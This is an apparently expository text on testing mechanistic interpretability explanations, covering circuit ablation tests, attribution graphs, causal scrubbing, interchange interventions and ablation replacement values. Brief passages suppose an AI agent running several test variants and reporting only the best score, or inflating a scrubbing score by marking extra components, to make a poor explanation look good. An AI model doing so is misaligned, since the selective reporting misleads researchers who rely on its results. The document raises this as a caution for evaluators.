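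A circuit stated as edges needs at least an edge test, because a node test leaves every connection between the circuit's components intact, including those the explanation omits. Suppose an explanation has head A influencing the output through head B, when A actually acts on the output directly, and B reads A and adjusts the strength of the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary component patching can't distinguish these structures. An explainer could therefore list the right heads, connect them wrongly and still pass a node test.

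Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show how much an edge-level claim can miss, using induction heads as their example. These heads continue a repeated pattern. If "Nathan" appears earlier in a text as the tokens "N" and "athan", an induction head helps the network predict "athan" after the next "N". In the simplest account, a head in an earlier layer marks each token with the token before it. The induction head looks for the mark that matches the current token, then copies the token at that position. This account makes three claims about where an induction head gets its information:

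- It gets the token to copy directly from that token's own position.
- It gets the token to search for directly from the current position.
- It gets the marks it searches through from the earlier head.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the three claims in a two-layer network with eight heads per layer and no MLP layers. They corrupted the paths that, according to the account, are unimportant inputs to two induction heads, then measured how much the network's loss (its prediction error) changed on each token. On their scale, 0% means the account is no better than saying the induction heads don't matter, and 100% means the loss never changes. The claims scored 64.1%, 48.7% and 53.3% separately, and 28.2% together.

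The researchers then noticed that several first-layer heads attend to their own position, so an induction head could also read a token's identity from them. The simple explanation had left out these paths, and counting them as important too raised the combined score to 48.6%. The revised explanation still missed about half of the effect.

### Evaluating the indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues found the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small by working backwards from the output. They replaced one head's output with its output on a prompt with three unrelated names, but only on the direct route from that head to the logits. For three heads in the last layers, this caused a large drop in the logit difference, and the researchers called these heads name movers. They then patched the routes from earlier heads into the name movers' queries, which determine where the name movers attend,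 and found four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. Wang and colleagues call the method path patching, but Miller and colleagues class it as an edge intervention because each patch covers one step between heads. ACDC, the algorithm in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), automates a similar search. It starts at the output, finds the important incoming edges and then examines the components at the other end of those edges.

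Wang and colleagues switched to a node test to evaluate the finished circuit. The circuit includes each of its 26 heads only at the positions where the head is supposed to act, which comes to 1.1% of all combinations of head and position. For every other combination, the researchers replaced the head's activation with its average over prompts with three unrelated names. Averaging removes what varies between those prompts and keeps what they share, such as the grammar. The average logit difference fell by 0.46 from 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of it.

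The researchers left the MLP layers intact when they measured the 87%. When they ablated all the MLP layers after the first, the network could no longer do the task. The 87% is therefore evidence about which attention heads matter when the MLP layers are intact. It doesn't show that the 26 heads alone are enough to identify the indirect object.

A circuit can also score high while missing components, as in the OR network. Wang and colleagues therefore add two criteria to faithfulness. Let *F*(*C*) be the average logit difference with only the circuit *C* left intact, and let *F*(*M*) be the same measure for the full network.

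Completeness requires that the circuit and the full network respond alike when both lose the same components. For every set *K* of components in the circuit, the incompleteness score

|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

should be small. In the OR network, a circuit that lists only A fails when *K* is A. Nothing remains of the circuit, but the full network still has B and carries on.

A circuit of 26 heads has more than 67 million such sets, so the researchers tested only some of them. The scores were small when they removed random sets or one whole group of heads, such as the name movers. They then added heads to *K* one by one, choosing each to make the score as large as possible. They found scores of up to 3.09 this way, nearly as large as the network's logit difference. The circuit therefore fails the completeness criterion on some sets, and Wang and colleagues say it doesn't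 pass their most challenging tests. The high-scoring sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers usually could not say what the heads in a set had in common.

Minimality checks for components that don't belong. Removing a component isn't always enough to show that it matters, because a duplicate may cover for it. For each component *v*, the researchers therefore look for some set *K* whose removal exposes the contribution of *v*:

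|*F*(*C* without *K* and *v*) − *F*(*C* without *K*)|

should be large for at least one *K*. In the OR network, removing A from the circuit {A, B} changes nothing, but removing B first and then A destroys the behaviour. All the heads in the indirect-object circuit had an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference. That is a low bar, particularly when the researchers can choose the most favourable *K* for each head.

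Faithfulness alone is a poor guide to which circuit is better. Wang and colleagues built a naïve circuit without the eight backup heads or the two heads that push against the right answer. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full network's, compared with a gap of 0.46 for the 26-head circuit, so it scored better on faithfulness. But when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads from both the naïve circuit and the full network, the network performed much better, which showed that the circuit was incomplete. The one-by-one search found similarly large scores for the naïve and 26-head circuits, so it could not distinguish them.

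Wang and colleagues also made a prediction they could check without ablation. If the network avoids whichever name appears twice, repeating the right name should cause more errors. They inserted an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", after the part that introduces John and Mary and before the part where John gives something away. The network then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the standard prompts. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the longer prompt wasn't the cause. The result supports the claim that the network uses repetition. But "Mary" was still the more probable name on most of the altered prompts, where both names appear twice, so the rule "drop the repeated name" can't be the network's whole method. Wang and colleagues say they don't fully understand what happens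 on these prompts, and that someone could have found the prompts without knowing the circuit.

### How the score changes with the test

The 87% comes from one version of the sufficiency test. Miller and colleagues list six choices that go into any such score: the size of the components, the type of intervention (node, edge or path), the replacement value, the token positions, the direction of the patch, and whether to replace the circuit or everything else. They compared seven published circuit studies and found that no two used the same combination.

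Miller and colleagues then re-scored the indirect-object circuit by the percentage of the full network's logit difference that it keeps. Each of three changes moved the score:

- Ablating edges instead of nodes gave substantially higher scores.
- Ignoring the circuit's token positions gave consistently lower scores than respecting them.
- Replacing activations with values from another prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, although the difference was not statistically significant for edges.

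Some combinations scored below 0% (the wrong name came out ahead) and others above 100%. A score above 100% means the ablated network favours the right name more strongly than the intact network does, so the ablated parts must have reduced that preference overall. The circuit is supposed to reproduce what the network does, so a score above 100% isn't better than 100%.

Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of connections between heads at specific positions. The test that best matches this claim involves ablating edges at specific positions, and the circuit's median score on that test was well above 100%. Miller and colleagues find this worrying. If Wang and colleagues had used that test, they might have trusted their circuit less or included different edges.

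Positions also mattered for a circuit that completes the documentation of Python functions in a small four-layer model. Its discoverers had specified the positions where each head acts but did not use them in their evaluation. When Miller and colleagues included the positions, the circuit scored low, which suggested that the heads were also important at other positions. The original list of heads could still be right even though the claim about positions was wrong.

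Miller and colleagues recommend testing edges if the explanation specifies edges, and specific positions if it specifies positions. For the other choices, they say there is often no clearly correct answer. The tester can at least make all these choices before seeing any scores. The same circuit can be tested in eight ways just by choosing between nodes and edges, between all positions and specific ones, and between replacing activations with averages and with values from another prompt. An AI agent that ran all eight tests and reported only the best score could make a poor circuit look good.

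To match the test to the claim, the tester has to know which connections and positions the claim covers. HyVE's final explanations don't list connections separately, so a tester would have to infer them from the prose. If the prose doesn't mention them, the tester can only test the nodes, and a pass would not be evidence about how the nodes are connected.

### Checking attribution graphs in larger models

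A single attention head or MLP layer in a large model can do many unrelated jobs, so a circuit made of whole components may be too coarse. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) instead describe circuits made of features in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller research model. They train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the original model's MLP layers using features, most of which are inactive on any given prompt. When this network replaced the MLP layers, the research model's most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of the test prompts.

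For each prompt, the researchers add a correction for the substitute's errors and hold the attention patterns fixed, so that the substitute's output matches the original model's exactly. They then build an attribution graph by calculating how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. The substitute may produce the same output through a different mechanism, so the graph is a hypothesis about the original model and still needs testing.

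To test a graph, Ameisen and colleagues change features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one route that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. The researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6 by setting them to the negative of their normal value. This weakened the last-digit route and left the size estimate mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the tens digit but calculated the last digit from 9+9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the separate routes than for any exact account of the arithmetic.

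In a broader check on 20 prompts, the researchers ablated every feature in each of the research model's graphs and compared the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. They also made the same changes to the substitute and to the original model. One layer later, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew over further layers, so a graph is less reliable for long chains of features than for short ones.

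Some of these tests are easier to pass than they look, because researchers usually hold attention fixed during the experiment as well as in the graph. A direct connection between two features then has a known, fixed strength, so suppressing one feature changes the next almost automatically. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that direct connections are "nearly forced to be confirmed". If a graph shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a word, then a drop in B after suppressing A is weak evidence for the graph. The effects on C and the word are more informative.

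The tester can also choose the layers and strength of the intervention. The researchers usually try several ranges of layers and use the one with the largest effect. They sometimes need to push a feature far below zero before the output changes. In a prompt where the model completes an acronym with "DAG", setting one feature to −1 times its normal value had only a minor effect, and a clear effect required −5 times. The features may still play the role shown in the graph, since one feature may carry only part of a signal. But the test is weaker when the tester can raise the strength until something happens than when they have to predict the size of the effect.

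Holding attention fixed also hides some mechanisms completely. When asked a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the model correctly picks option B, 1945. The graph traces this answer to features at option B but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that step works through attention. Interventions on the graph's features could all succeed without explaining this central step.

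Ameisen and colleagues' simplified diagrams have not been tested for sufficiency either. The researchers chose not to run that test because the diagrams often omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognise a prompt as a maths problem. Each diagram is therefore a set of claims about particular steps, some of them checked, and not a complete list of what the model needs.

The open-source library *circuit-tracer* lets researchers build attribution graphs, set features to any value and observe the output. Automated explanations aren't always tested with such interventions. *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a pipeline that interprets attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The pipeline is checked using scores calculated from the graph and the stability of the results across prompts. Its developer had planned causal interventions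 but not yet implemented them. A stable interpretation of a graph could still be wrong about the model, because the graph describes a substitute for the model.

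## Testing what each part computes: causal scrubbing and interchange interventions

An ablation test uses the explanation's list of components, and sometimes the connections between them, but never the roles it assigns to them. Suppose an AI system swapped the two roles in the fraction model, saying that the MLP layer averages over positions and the head marks each "x". The sufficiency test would involve ablating the same components as for the correct explanation and would give the same score, so the wrong explanation would pass too. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues point out in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* that ablations generally suit claims about which components matter, but not claims about what information each one processes.

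A tester can design a separate patch for each role, as in the earlier predictions for the fraction model. HyVE leaves that design to the agent that wrote the hypothesis, and its agents sometimes planned tests that a wrong description would also pass. In causal scrubbing, a program designs the test instead. It determines which replacements should be harmless if the explanation is right, makes as many of them as it can at once, and measures how well the network still performs. The method comes from *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post by Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

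### Writing the explanation as two graphs

Since the program can't work from prose, someone first has to write the explanation as a hypothesis with three parts, *h* = (*G*, *I*, *c*):

- *G* is the network drawn as a graph. Each node is a computation, and arrows show which results it uses.
- *I* is the interpretation, a simpler graph whose nodes compute things a person can understand, such as whether a number is above 3.
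- *c* is the correspondence. It matches each node of *I* with the node of *G* that is supposed to compute it.

*G* must give the same output as the network on every input in the dataset, but the tester can choose how finely to divide it. A node might be a whole layer or part of one head's output. Every arrow in *I* needs a matching arrow in *G*. Under the hypothesis, any node of *G* without a counterpart in *I* is irrelevant. The correspondence doesn't specify how the network encodes a value, so the explainer doesn't need to know which vector stands for "yes".

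In Redwood Research's worked example, a network reads three numbers, *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, and gives a yes-or-no answer. Components A, B and C each receive all three numbers, and D combines their outputs into the answer. According to the explanation, A computes whether *x*₁ is above 3, B computes whether *x*₂ is above 3, and D computes whether at least one of *x*₁ and *x*₂ is above 3. Under this explanation, C and *x*₃ are irrelevant.

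### Scrubbing the example by hand

The first number is above 3 in both of the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so if the explanation is right, the tester can run the network on (5, 6, 7), insert A's activation from (8, 0, 4) and still get "yes". The two activations don't have to be identical, as long as the rest of the network doesn't use the difference. The tester can also swap D's activation, because the right answer is "yes" for both inputs, but not B's, because 6 is above 3 and 0 is not.

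The tester can also replace anything that is irrelevant according to the explanation. D can receive C's output from any input. A can receive any values for *x*₂ and *x*₃, and B any values for *x*₁ and *x*₃.

Making all these replacements together requires giving A and B different versions of the same number. The method therefore unrolls the network into a tree, in which every path from input to output starts from its own copy of the input. Replacing an activation in the tree means changing all the copies of the input that lead to it. Path patching uses the same kind of copying.

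The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards:

1. It draws a random reference input from the dataset and keeps its label for scoring.
2. For each important node that feeds the current one, it draws a random input that gives the matching node of *I* the same value as the current input does.
3. It repeats step 2 for that node, with the newly drawn input as the current one, until it reaches the network's input.
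4. For all the irrelevant nodes that feed the current one, it draws a single random input and uses their activations on it.
5. It computes the current node from the activations it has collected.

Here is one scrubbed run for the reference input (5, 6, 7), where the right answer is "yes":

| Node | What the drawn input must have | Input drawn | What the node receives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
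| D | *x*₁ or *x*₂ above 3, like (5, 6, 7) | (1, 9, 2) | The results of A, B and C below | Yes |
| A | *x*₁ not above 3, like (1, 9, 2) | (2, 7, 7) | *x*₁ = 2, with random *x*₂ = 4 and *x*₃ = 1 | No |
| B | *x*₂ above 3, like (1, 9, 2) | (0, 8, 3) | *x*₂ = 8, with random *x*₁ = 9 and *x*₃ = 0 | Yes |
| C | Nothing | (3, 1, 8) | (3, 1, 8) | Irrelevant |

Nothing from the reference input has survived except the fact that the answer should be "yes". If the explanation is right, that is enough, and the network still answers correctly. The program repeats this for many reference inputs and compares two averages:

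E_scrubbed[*f*] ≈ E[*f*].

Here *f* is the measure of performance, usually the loss. The left side is its average over scrubbed runs, and the right side its average over ordinary runs. The replacement values always come from other inputs because zeros and averages could put the network in states it never reaches without intervention.

### How the test catches a wrong role

Suppose each number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, and the network works as described. An explainer gets one detail wrong and writes that A checks whether *x*₁ is above 6. The explanation still passes the sufficiency test because its list of components is right.

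Under this explanation, A should treat 5 and 2 alike, since neither is above 6. The program can therefore give A a 2 in place of a 5. When *x*₂ is 6, the output is still "yes", because B is enough to produce it. But when the input is (5, 0, 7), only A can produce the correct "yes", so the replacement changes the output to "no".

The mistake only matters when *x*₁ is at most 6 and *x*₂ is at most 3, which is true of 28% of inputs. The explanation treats all of these inputs as equivalent, but the right answer is "yes" for the three sevenths where *x*₁ is 4, 5 or 6 and "no" for the rest. On these inputs the scrubbed network outputs "yes" three sevenths of the time regardless of the right answer, so it is correct 25/49 of the time, or about 51%. It is always correct on the other 72% of inputs, so its overall accuracy is 86%.

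A second explainer gets the thresholds right but swaps the components, saying that A checks *x*₂ and B checks *x*₁. The interpretation still gives the right answer for every input, because the order of the checks in an "or" doesn't matter. But the program feeds A a random *x*₁ and B a random *x*₂, since under this explanation those numbers are irrelevant. The scrubbed network therefore outputs "yes" 84% of the time, whatever the reference input is. The right answer is also "yes" for 84% of inputs, so the two agree 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 73% of the time. Shuffling the network's outputs among the inputs would give the same figure, so this explanation recovers nothing.

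### What a scrubbing score measures

Causal scrubbing tests whether inputs that are equivalent under the explanation are interchangeable in the network. The program checks only whether two inputs give a node the same value, and doesn't otherwise use the values that the interpretation computes. Redwood Research acknowledges that this is weaker than testing whether the explanation is right about what a component represents.

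The difference affects the fraction model. Take the wrong claim that its head gives each "x" double weight. If a fraction *p* of the tokens so far are x's, the head should then output

2*p* / (1 + *p*).

At *p* = 1/3 this gives 1/2, which is wrong. But the formula gives a different result for every value of *p*, so two inputs match under the wrong description exactly when they match under the right one. Causal scrubbing would therefore allow the same replacements for both descriptions and give them the same score. To tell the descriptions apart, a tester would have to compare the predicted output with the real one.

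### A network that checks parentheses

Redwood Research applied the method to a three-layer transformer, with two heads per layer, that labels strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. For example, "(())" is balanced, but "())(" is unbalanced even though it has two of each kind, because its second closing parenthesis has nothing to close. The intact network labeled 99.99% of the random test strings correctly.

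Earlier work had suggested that three heads matter most for the answer. Two of them, the count heads, check that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The third, the depth head, checks that the openings never outnumber the closings at any point when reading from the right. The researchers scored this account at 88% on a scale where 100% is the intact network's loss and 0% is its loss when its outputs are shuffled among the inputs.

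Scrubbing hurt performance mostly on balanced strings, where the scrubbed network's loss was 1.31. The count heads also check that the string begins with an opening parenthesis, which the first explanation left out. That explanation let the program insert a count head's activation from a string such as ")(" into a run on a balanced string, since both have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The inserted activation marked the string as unbalanced, so the network gave the wrong answer. Once the researchers added the missing check to the explanation, the program could no longer make that replacement. The loss on balanced strings fell to 0.65 and the score rose to 93%.

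This was a mistake about a role, and correcting it improved the score. But the researchers note that they could not have known from the 88% alone that anything was missing. Few random strings begin with a closing parenthesis and have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so the wrong role gives the same result as the right one on most of the dataset.

They went on to add claims about where the heads get their information:

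| Explanation | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Count heads check for equal numbers, depth head checks depth | 88% |
| Count heads also check the first parenthesis | 93% |
| The same, with the source of the count heads' information | 88% |
| The same, with the source of the depth head's information | 84% |
| The same, with both sources | 72% |

The scores fall because each added claim allows more replacements. In the most detailed version, a single run could combine up to 51 different inputs. A vague explanation can score higher than a detailed one because it allows fewer replacements, so a tester can't rank explanations by score alone.

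A control experiment makes the 88% score less impressive as evidence that the count heads rely on a first-layer head that computes the proportion of opening parentheses. When the researchers replaced the first-layer head's output on the relevant routes with its output on a random string, the score was still 84%. An explanation in which the head is irrelevant on those routes would therefore have scored only four points lower.

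The 72% is also less impressive than it seems. It corresponds to a loss of 1.22, while a model that ignored its input and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26%, the share of strings that are balanced, would have a loss of 0.57. The scrubbed network does worse because it is very confident even when it is wrong. Its accuracy was 82%, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". The researchers still consider the explanation meaningful, but it leaves out a good deal of what the network does.

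### Induction heads

Redwood Research next applied the method to induction heads, its second application, using a two-layer language model without MLP layers. It began with the same simple account that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested, in which only the marks for the search come from first-layer heads. On ordinary web text, at places where induction is likely to help, this account recovered only 35% of the performance.

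The researchers made three changes:

- The induction head can match a run of three tokens instead of one.
- The token it copies and the token it searches for can also depend on what the first layer writes at their own positions.
- Three first-layer heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token count as important, but only for the part of their output they would produce if each position attended only to itself.

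The revised account recovered 86%. The rise shows that the network uses information the simple account left out. It is weaker evidence about the parts' roles, because the changes mostly open additional routes for information. Chan and colleagues note that an early version of the induction hypothesis specifies only which paths matter, not which heuristics the model uses. Opening a route generally raises the score because it rules out some replacements, and an explanation that opened every route completely would score 100% without explaining anything.

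These scores aren't comparable with the lower ones from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' path-patching test, which measured how much the loss changed on each token. Causal scrubbing compares average losses, so an increase on one token can cancel a decrease on another.

The researchers who introduced causal scrubbing were later unsure what their percentage scores meant. One of them wrote that he had wrongly believed he knew how to interpret them. He could not say whether a low score meant that an explanation was basically wrong or mostly right with minor parts missing.

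### Interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing checks that certain replacements leave performance unchanged. An interchange intervention also tests replacements that should change the answer, and checks that the new answer matches the explanation's prediction.

The tester picks a base input and a source input. They run the network on the base input, but with one component set to its activation on the source input. They also run the explanation's algorithm on the base input, with the matching step set to its value on the source input. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of these trials in which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

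In the three-number example, with (1, 0, 7) as the base and (5, 2, 4) as the source, the network outputs "no" on the base. After A is swapped, the correct explanation predicts "yes", because A's new value indicates that *x*₁ is above 3, and the network outputs "yes". The explanation in which A checks for numbers above 6 predicts "no", so the trial counts against it. Its prediction is wrong whenever the source's *x*₁ is 4, 5 or 6 and the base's *x*₂ is at most 3, which happens in 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of trials.

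| Explanation | Sufficiency test | Right answers after scrubbing | Interchange accuracy, swapping A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A checks for numbers above 6 | 100% | 86% | 88% |
| A and B have each other's roles | 100% | 73% | 73% |

When A and B are mixed up, the prediction depends on the source's *x*₂ and the base's *x*₁, while the network's answer depends on the source's *x*₁ and the base's *x*₂. The prediction and the answer agree 73% of the time only because "yes" is common. An interchange accuracy of 73% can therefore be mere chance, so a tester needs to know the chance level before interpreting the score.

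The theory behind the test is causal abstraction, which studies when a simple causal model is an accurate summary of a more detailed one. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, state the condition as

τ(Solve(*L*_*i*)) = Solve(*H*_ω(*i*)).

*L* is the network and *H* is the explanation's algorithm. *L*_*i* is the network under an intervention *i*, and Solve gives the values of all its variables. The function τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Intervening on the network and translating the resulting values should give the same values as translating the intervention and running the algorithm under it.

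Interchange interventions make this practical because nobody has to write down the translation. The tester doesn't need to know which vector represents "above 3", because running the network on an input with a number above 3 produces it. The drawback is that the tester usually compares only the final outputs, so 100% accuracy doesn't guarantee that every intermediate value matches.

Geiger and colleagues also describe an alignment, which assigns each variable in the algorithm its own set of network variables and ignores the rest. The test can fail because the alignment is wrong even when the algorithm is right. In one of their examples, a network computes whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1. It stores them in two hidden values that mix them by a rotation of 20 degrees:

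*y*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ + 0.34*x*₂ and *y*₂ = −0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂.

The network then undoes the rotation and outputs 1 if the two recovered numbers add up to exactly 2. Suppose an explainer correctly describes the network as storing both inputs and combining them with "and", but wrongly places *x*₁ in *y*₁. The tester takes (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and replaces the base's *y*₁ with the source's. If the explanation were right, the output would be 1. In the network, *y*₁ becomes 1.28 while *y*₂ stays at 0.94, so the recovered numbers add up to about 2.20 and the output is 0. Swapping along the rotated direction that actually holds *x*₁ would give an output of 1.

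This kind of false fail is a concern in language models, where researchers think many concepts are spread across several neurons. Geiger and colleagues extend the theory to interventions on directions that span several neurons. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes the choice of alignments to test as a clear limitation of the approach, because a tester who tries the wrong ones may miss a structure that exists. An AI-written explanation that names only whole heads and layers could fail for this reason even if it describes the algorithm correctly.

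### Which test is stricter

Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) show in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* that causal scrubbing and Geiger and colleagues' method each accept some explanations that the other rejects. A third, related approach also accepts some explanations that at least one of these two rejects.

Interchange interventions test the claimed meaning of a component's value more strictly than causal scrubbing does. In causal scrubbing, the interpretation only determines which replacements are allowed, and every allowed replacement leaves the values it assigns unchanged. Jenner and colleagues give the extreme example of an interpretation in which every node stores everything it receives. No two different inputs are then equivalent, so the program can't replace anything, and the explanation gets a perfect score. The same interpretation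 would fail an interchange test, because it would have to predict the network's answer and it only produces a copy of the input. The claim that the fraction model's head gives double weight to each "x" would also fail, since it predicts 1/2 where the network outputs 1/3.

Interchange accuracy also counts each trial separately, whereas causal scrubbing compares averages. If scrubbing raised the loss by 1 on half the inputs and lowered it by 1 on the other half, the average would stay the same and the explanation would look perfect.

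Causal scrubbing is stricter in that it mixes inputs more thoroughly. Suppose component P feeds both Q and the output, and Q also feeds the output. In the ordinary network, Q and the output receive the same value of P. In the unrolled tree, they receive separate copies of P, whose values can come from different inputs. A network might depend on the two values coming from the same input, perhaps because Q cancels part of what P sends to the output. If the explanation omits this dependence, causal scrubbing may reveal the omission when interchange interventions on the ordinary network would not.

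The number of components swapped at once also matters. Early versions of interchange interventions swapped one at a time, and Jenner and colleagues constructed a network on which this test fails. A simpler variant has five identical components that each check whether a number is above 3, and the network outputs the majority answer. An explanation describes four of them correctly but wrongly describes the fifth as checking whether the number is even. Swapping any one component never changes the network's answer, because the other four outvote it. The explanation also predicts no change, because at least three of its five votes are still right, so swapping one component at a time can't reveal the error.

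If we now swap two of the correctly described components, with a base of 5 and a source of 2, the network still answers "yes" by three votes to two. But 5 isn't even, so the explanation has only two votes for "yes" and predicts "no". Later versions of the method allow swaps like this, and testers should use them whenever a network may contain backups.

Jenner and colleagues mention accepting an explanation only if it passes every test, but they doubt that the strictest standard is always best. It would force explanations to include more of the network, and its benefits are poorly understood. For an AI-written explanation that specifies a definite algorithm, though, the two tests are useful together, because interchange interventions check that the algorithm predicts changes in the answer and causal scrubbing checks whether it has left something out.

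### The cost of scrubbing a large model

Causal scrubbing is slow on densely connected explanations because the algorithm visits each important node once for every path from it to the output. Suppose an explanation of a 12-layer network names two components per layer, and each reads both of those in the layer before. That gives 2¹² = 4,096 paths. With four components per layer, there are about 16.8 million. A single interchange intervention needs only a run on each source input and a run on the base. Jenner and colleagues suggest that scrubbing a random part of the tree could save time, but they don't know whether this would keep the extra strictness.

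The program also needs other inputs that match the current one. For the parenthesis checker, the researchers could draw on 100,000 strings. In ordinary text, a more detailed role has fewer matches. Redwood Research gives the example of a first name that appears at three particular positions in a text, with a last name at the positions that follow. Probably only one text on the web fits that description, so there would be nothing to swap it with.

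Continuous values cause a similar problem, because the method requires an exact match. If a component tracks temperature, for example, an input with a value of 20.1 can't replace one with 20.2, even if the network hardly distinguishes them. Redwood Research experimented with a version that allows approximate matches but reports unresolved conceptual problems with it.

Someone also has to turn the explanation into graphs. An AI system could fill in details the prose leaves out, and Redwood Research lists AI-assisted explanations among the uses it hoped for with causal scrubbing. But the system could also inflate the score by marking extra components as important or by describing roles so finely that few inputs count as equivalent, so a reader would need to see the graphs as well as the score.

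Few researchers have adopted causal scrubbing. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop it, later suggested that it is moderately annoying to implement and that it makes explanations look bad because, in his view, they are bad. He called the results on the indirect-object task mediocre and said that the team's negative results led it to abandon interpretability research a few months later. Another researcher replied that the published explanation of a small network that does modular arithmetic had held up quite well when he tested it with causal scrubbing.

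## Choosing the replacement value: zero, mean or resample

Redwood Research resamples, taking replacement values from other inputs. Wang and colleagues used mean values when they scored the indirect-object circuit, and Khan and colleagues used zeros on the addition circuit in Llama-3-8B. All three choices remove the information a component carries about the current input, but they differ in what else they remove, so a component can look essential under one choice and irrelevant under another.

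### What each replacement removes

A component's output usually has a part that is the same for every prompt and a part that varies. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation keeps the constant part. Resampling keeps the constant part and the usual spread of values, but breaks the link between those values and the prompt. A tester can also add Gaussian noise to the activation or, as Li and Janson (2024) proposed in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, replace it with the constant that reduces the model's performance least.

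| Replacement | Claim it tests | What it leaves in place | How it can create an unnatural state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | The network doesn't need this component to output anything | Nothing from the component | Zero may be far from every value the component takes |
| Gaussian noise | The behaviour survives a blurred signal | Whatever is strong enough to show through the noise | The noise can point in directions that no real input produces |
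| Mean | The component's average value would do as well | Whatever the averaged prompts share | The component may never take its average value |
| Resample | The behaviour doesn't need this component's information about the prompt | The component's usual range of values | The value is real but may contradict the other components |
| Best constant | Some fixed value would do as well | Anything that a fixed value can supply | The search looks for low damage, not for realistic values |

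Adding noise is the method that least fits the claims an explanation is likely to make, because the result depends on how much noise the tester adds. Redwood Research points out that noise may have no effect if the activations are much larger than the noise, and that otherwise it takes the network away from its normal states. Li and Janson call it a partial ablation because the noisy activation still depends on the prompt.

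### Three small cases

Suppose a component outputs 5 on every input, so it carries no information about the input, and the network's output copies the component's value. Zero ablation changes the network's output from 5 to 0. Mean and resample ablation change nothing, because the component's mean and its value on any other input are both 5.

Suppose a component outputs +1 or −1 equally often, and the rest of the network uses only its size, which is always 1. Zero ablation changes the size to 0. Mean ablation does the same, because the average of +1 and −1 is 0. Resampling inserts +1 or −1, both of size 1, so the network's output stays the same.

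In the last case, components A and B always have the same value, +1 or −1, and the network outputs A − B, which is always 0. The tester replaces only A. Under mean ablation, A becomes 0, so the output is +1 or −1 and the squared error is 1. Under resampling, A's new value matches B's half the time, giving a squared error of 0. Otherwise the output is +2 or −2, giving a squared error of 4. The average is 2, twice the error under mean ablation.

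These are the average squared errors:

| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5, and the output copies it | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 or −1, and only the size is used | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two equal values that cancel, one replaced | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Only the last column is lowest in every row, because the tester picks the constant based on its results. Adding noise to A in the cancelling pair would give an error equal to the variance of the noise, so the tester could make A look as important or unimportant as they liked by changing the amount of noise.

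Replacing both A and B gives different results again. Under mean ablation, both become 0 and the output is correct. Resampling also gives the correct output if both values come from one other input, but the average error is 2 if they come from separate inputs. A tester who resamples several components therefore has to decide whether to draw one input for all of them or one for each.

The choice of value can also change which component appears most important. *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, a forum post, reports that replacing with zeros and replacing with averages identified different attention heads as the largest contributor to one feature. The post covers only one feature in one layer of one model, but it found no principled reason to prefer the result from zeros.

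### The constant that does the least damage

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt performance. It can delete information the network was using, or it can insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. A spoofed network might treat the prompt as a different one, or it might receive contradictory signals and end up in a state it was not trained to handle. In the cancelling pair, resampling gives an error of 2. Deletion contributes 1, and spoofing contributes the other 1 because A now carries a definite value that is wrong half the time.

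To keep spoofing low, Li and Janson replace the activation *z* with the constant *c* that minimises

*g*(*c*) = E[*L*(*M*(*x* | do(*z* = *c*)), *M*(*x*))].

Here *L* measures how far the ablated network's prediction is from the full network's, and E is the average over the task's prompts. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average. Zero and mean ablation each use one constant. Resampling uses a random value drawn independently of the prompt, so its expected damage is an average of *g*(*c*) over the values drawn, and that average can't be lower than the minimum of *g*.

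In practice the tester has to search for the constant. According to *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, the search starts from the component's average on the task and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps. The search stops early if the loss on separate validation prompts no longer improves.

The choice of replacement value makes a large difference in GPT-2 small. Li and Janson ablated its heads and MLP layers one at a time on the indirect-object task. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zeros, 18% as much as resampling from other prompts in the task, and 33% as much as the mean. It did 89% as much damage as values from a matched prompt with different names. Since the best constant carries no information about the prompt, Li and Janson attribute all the extra damage from zeros, means and other prompts in the task to spoofing.

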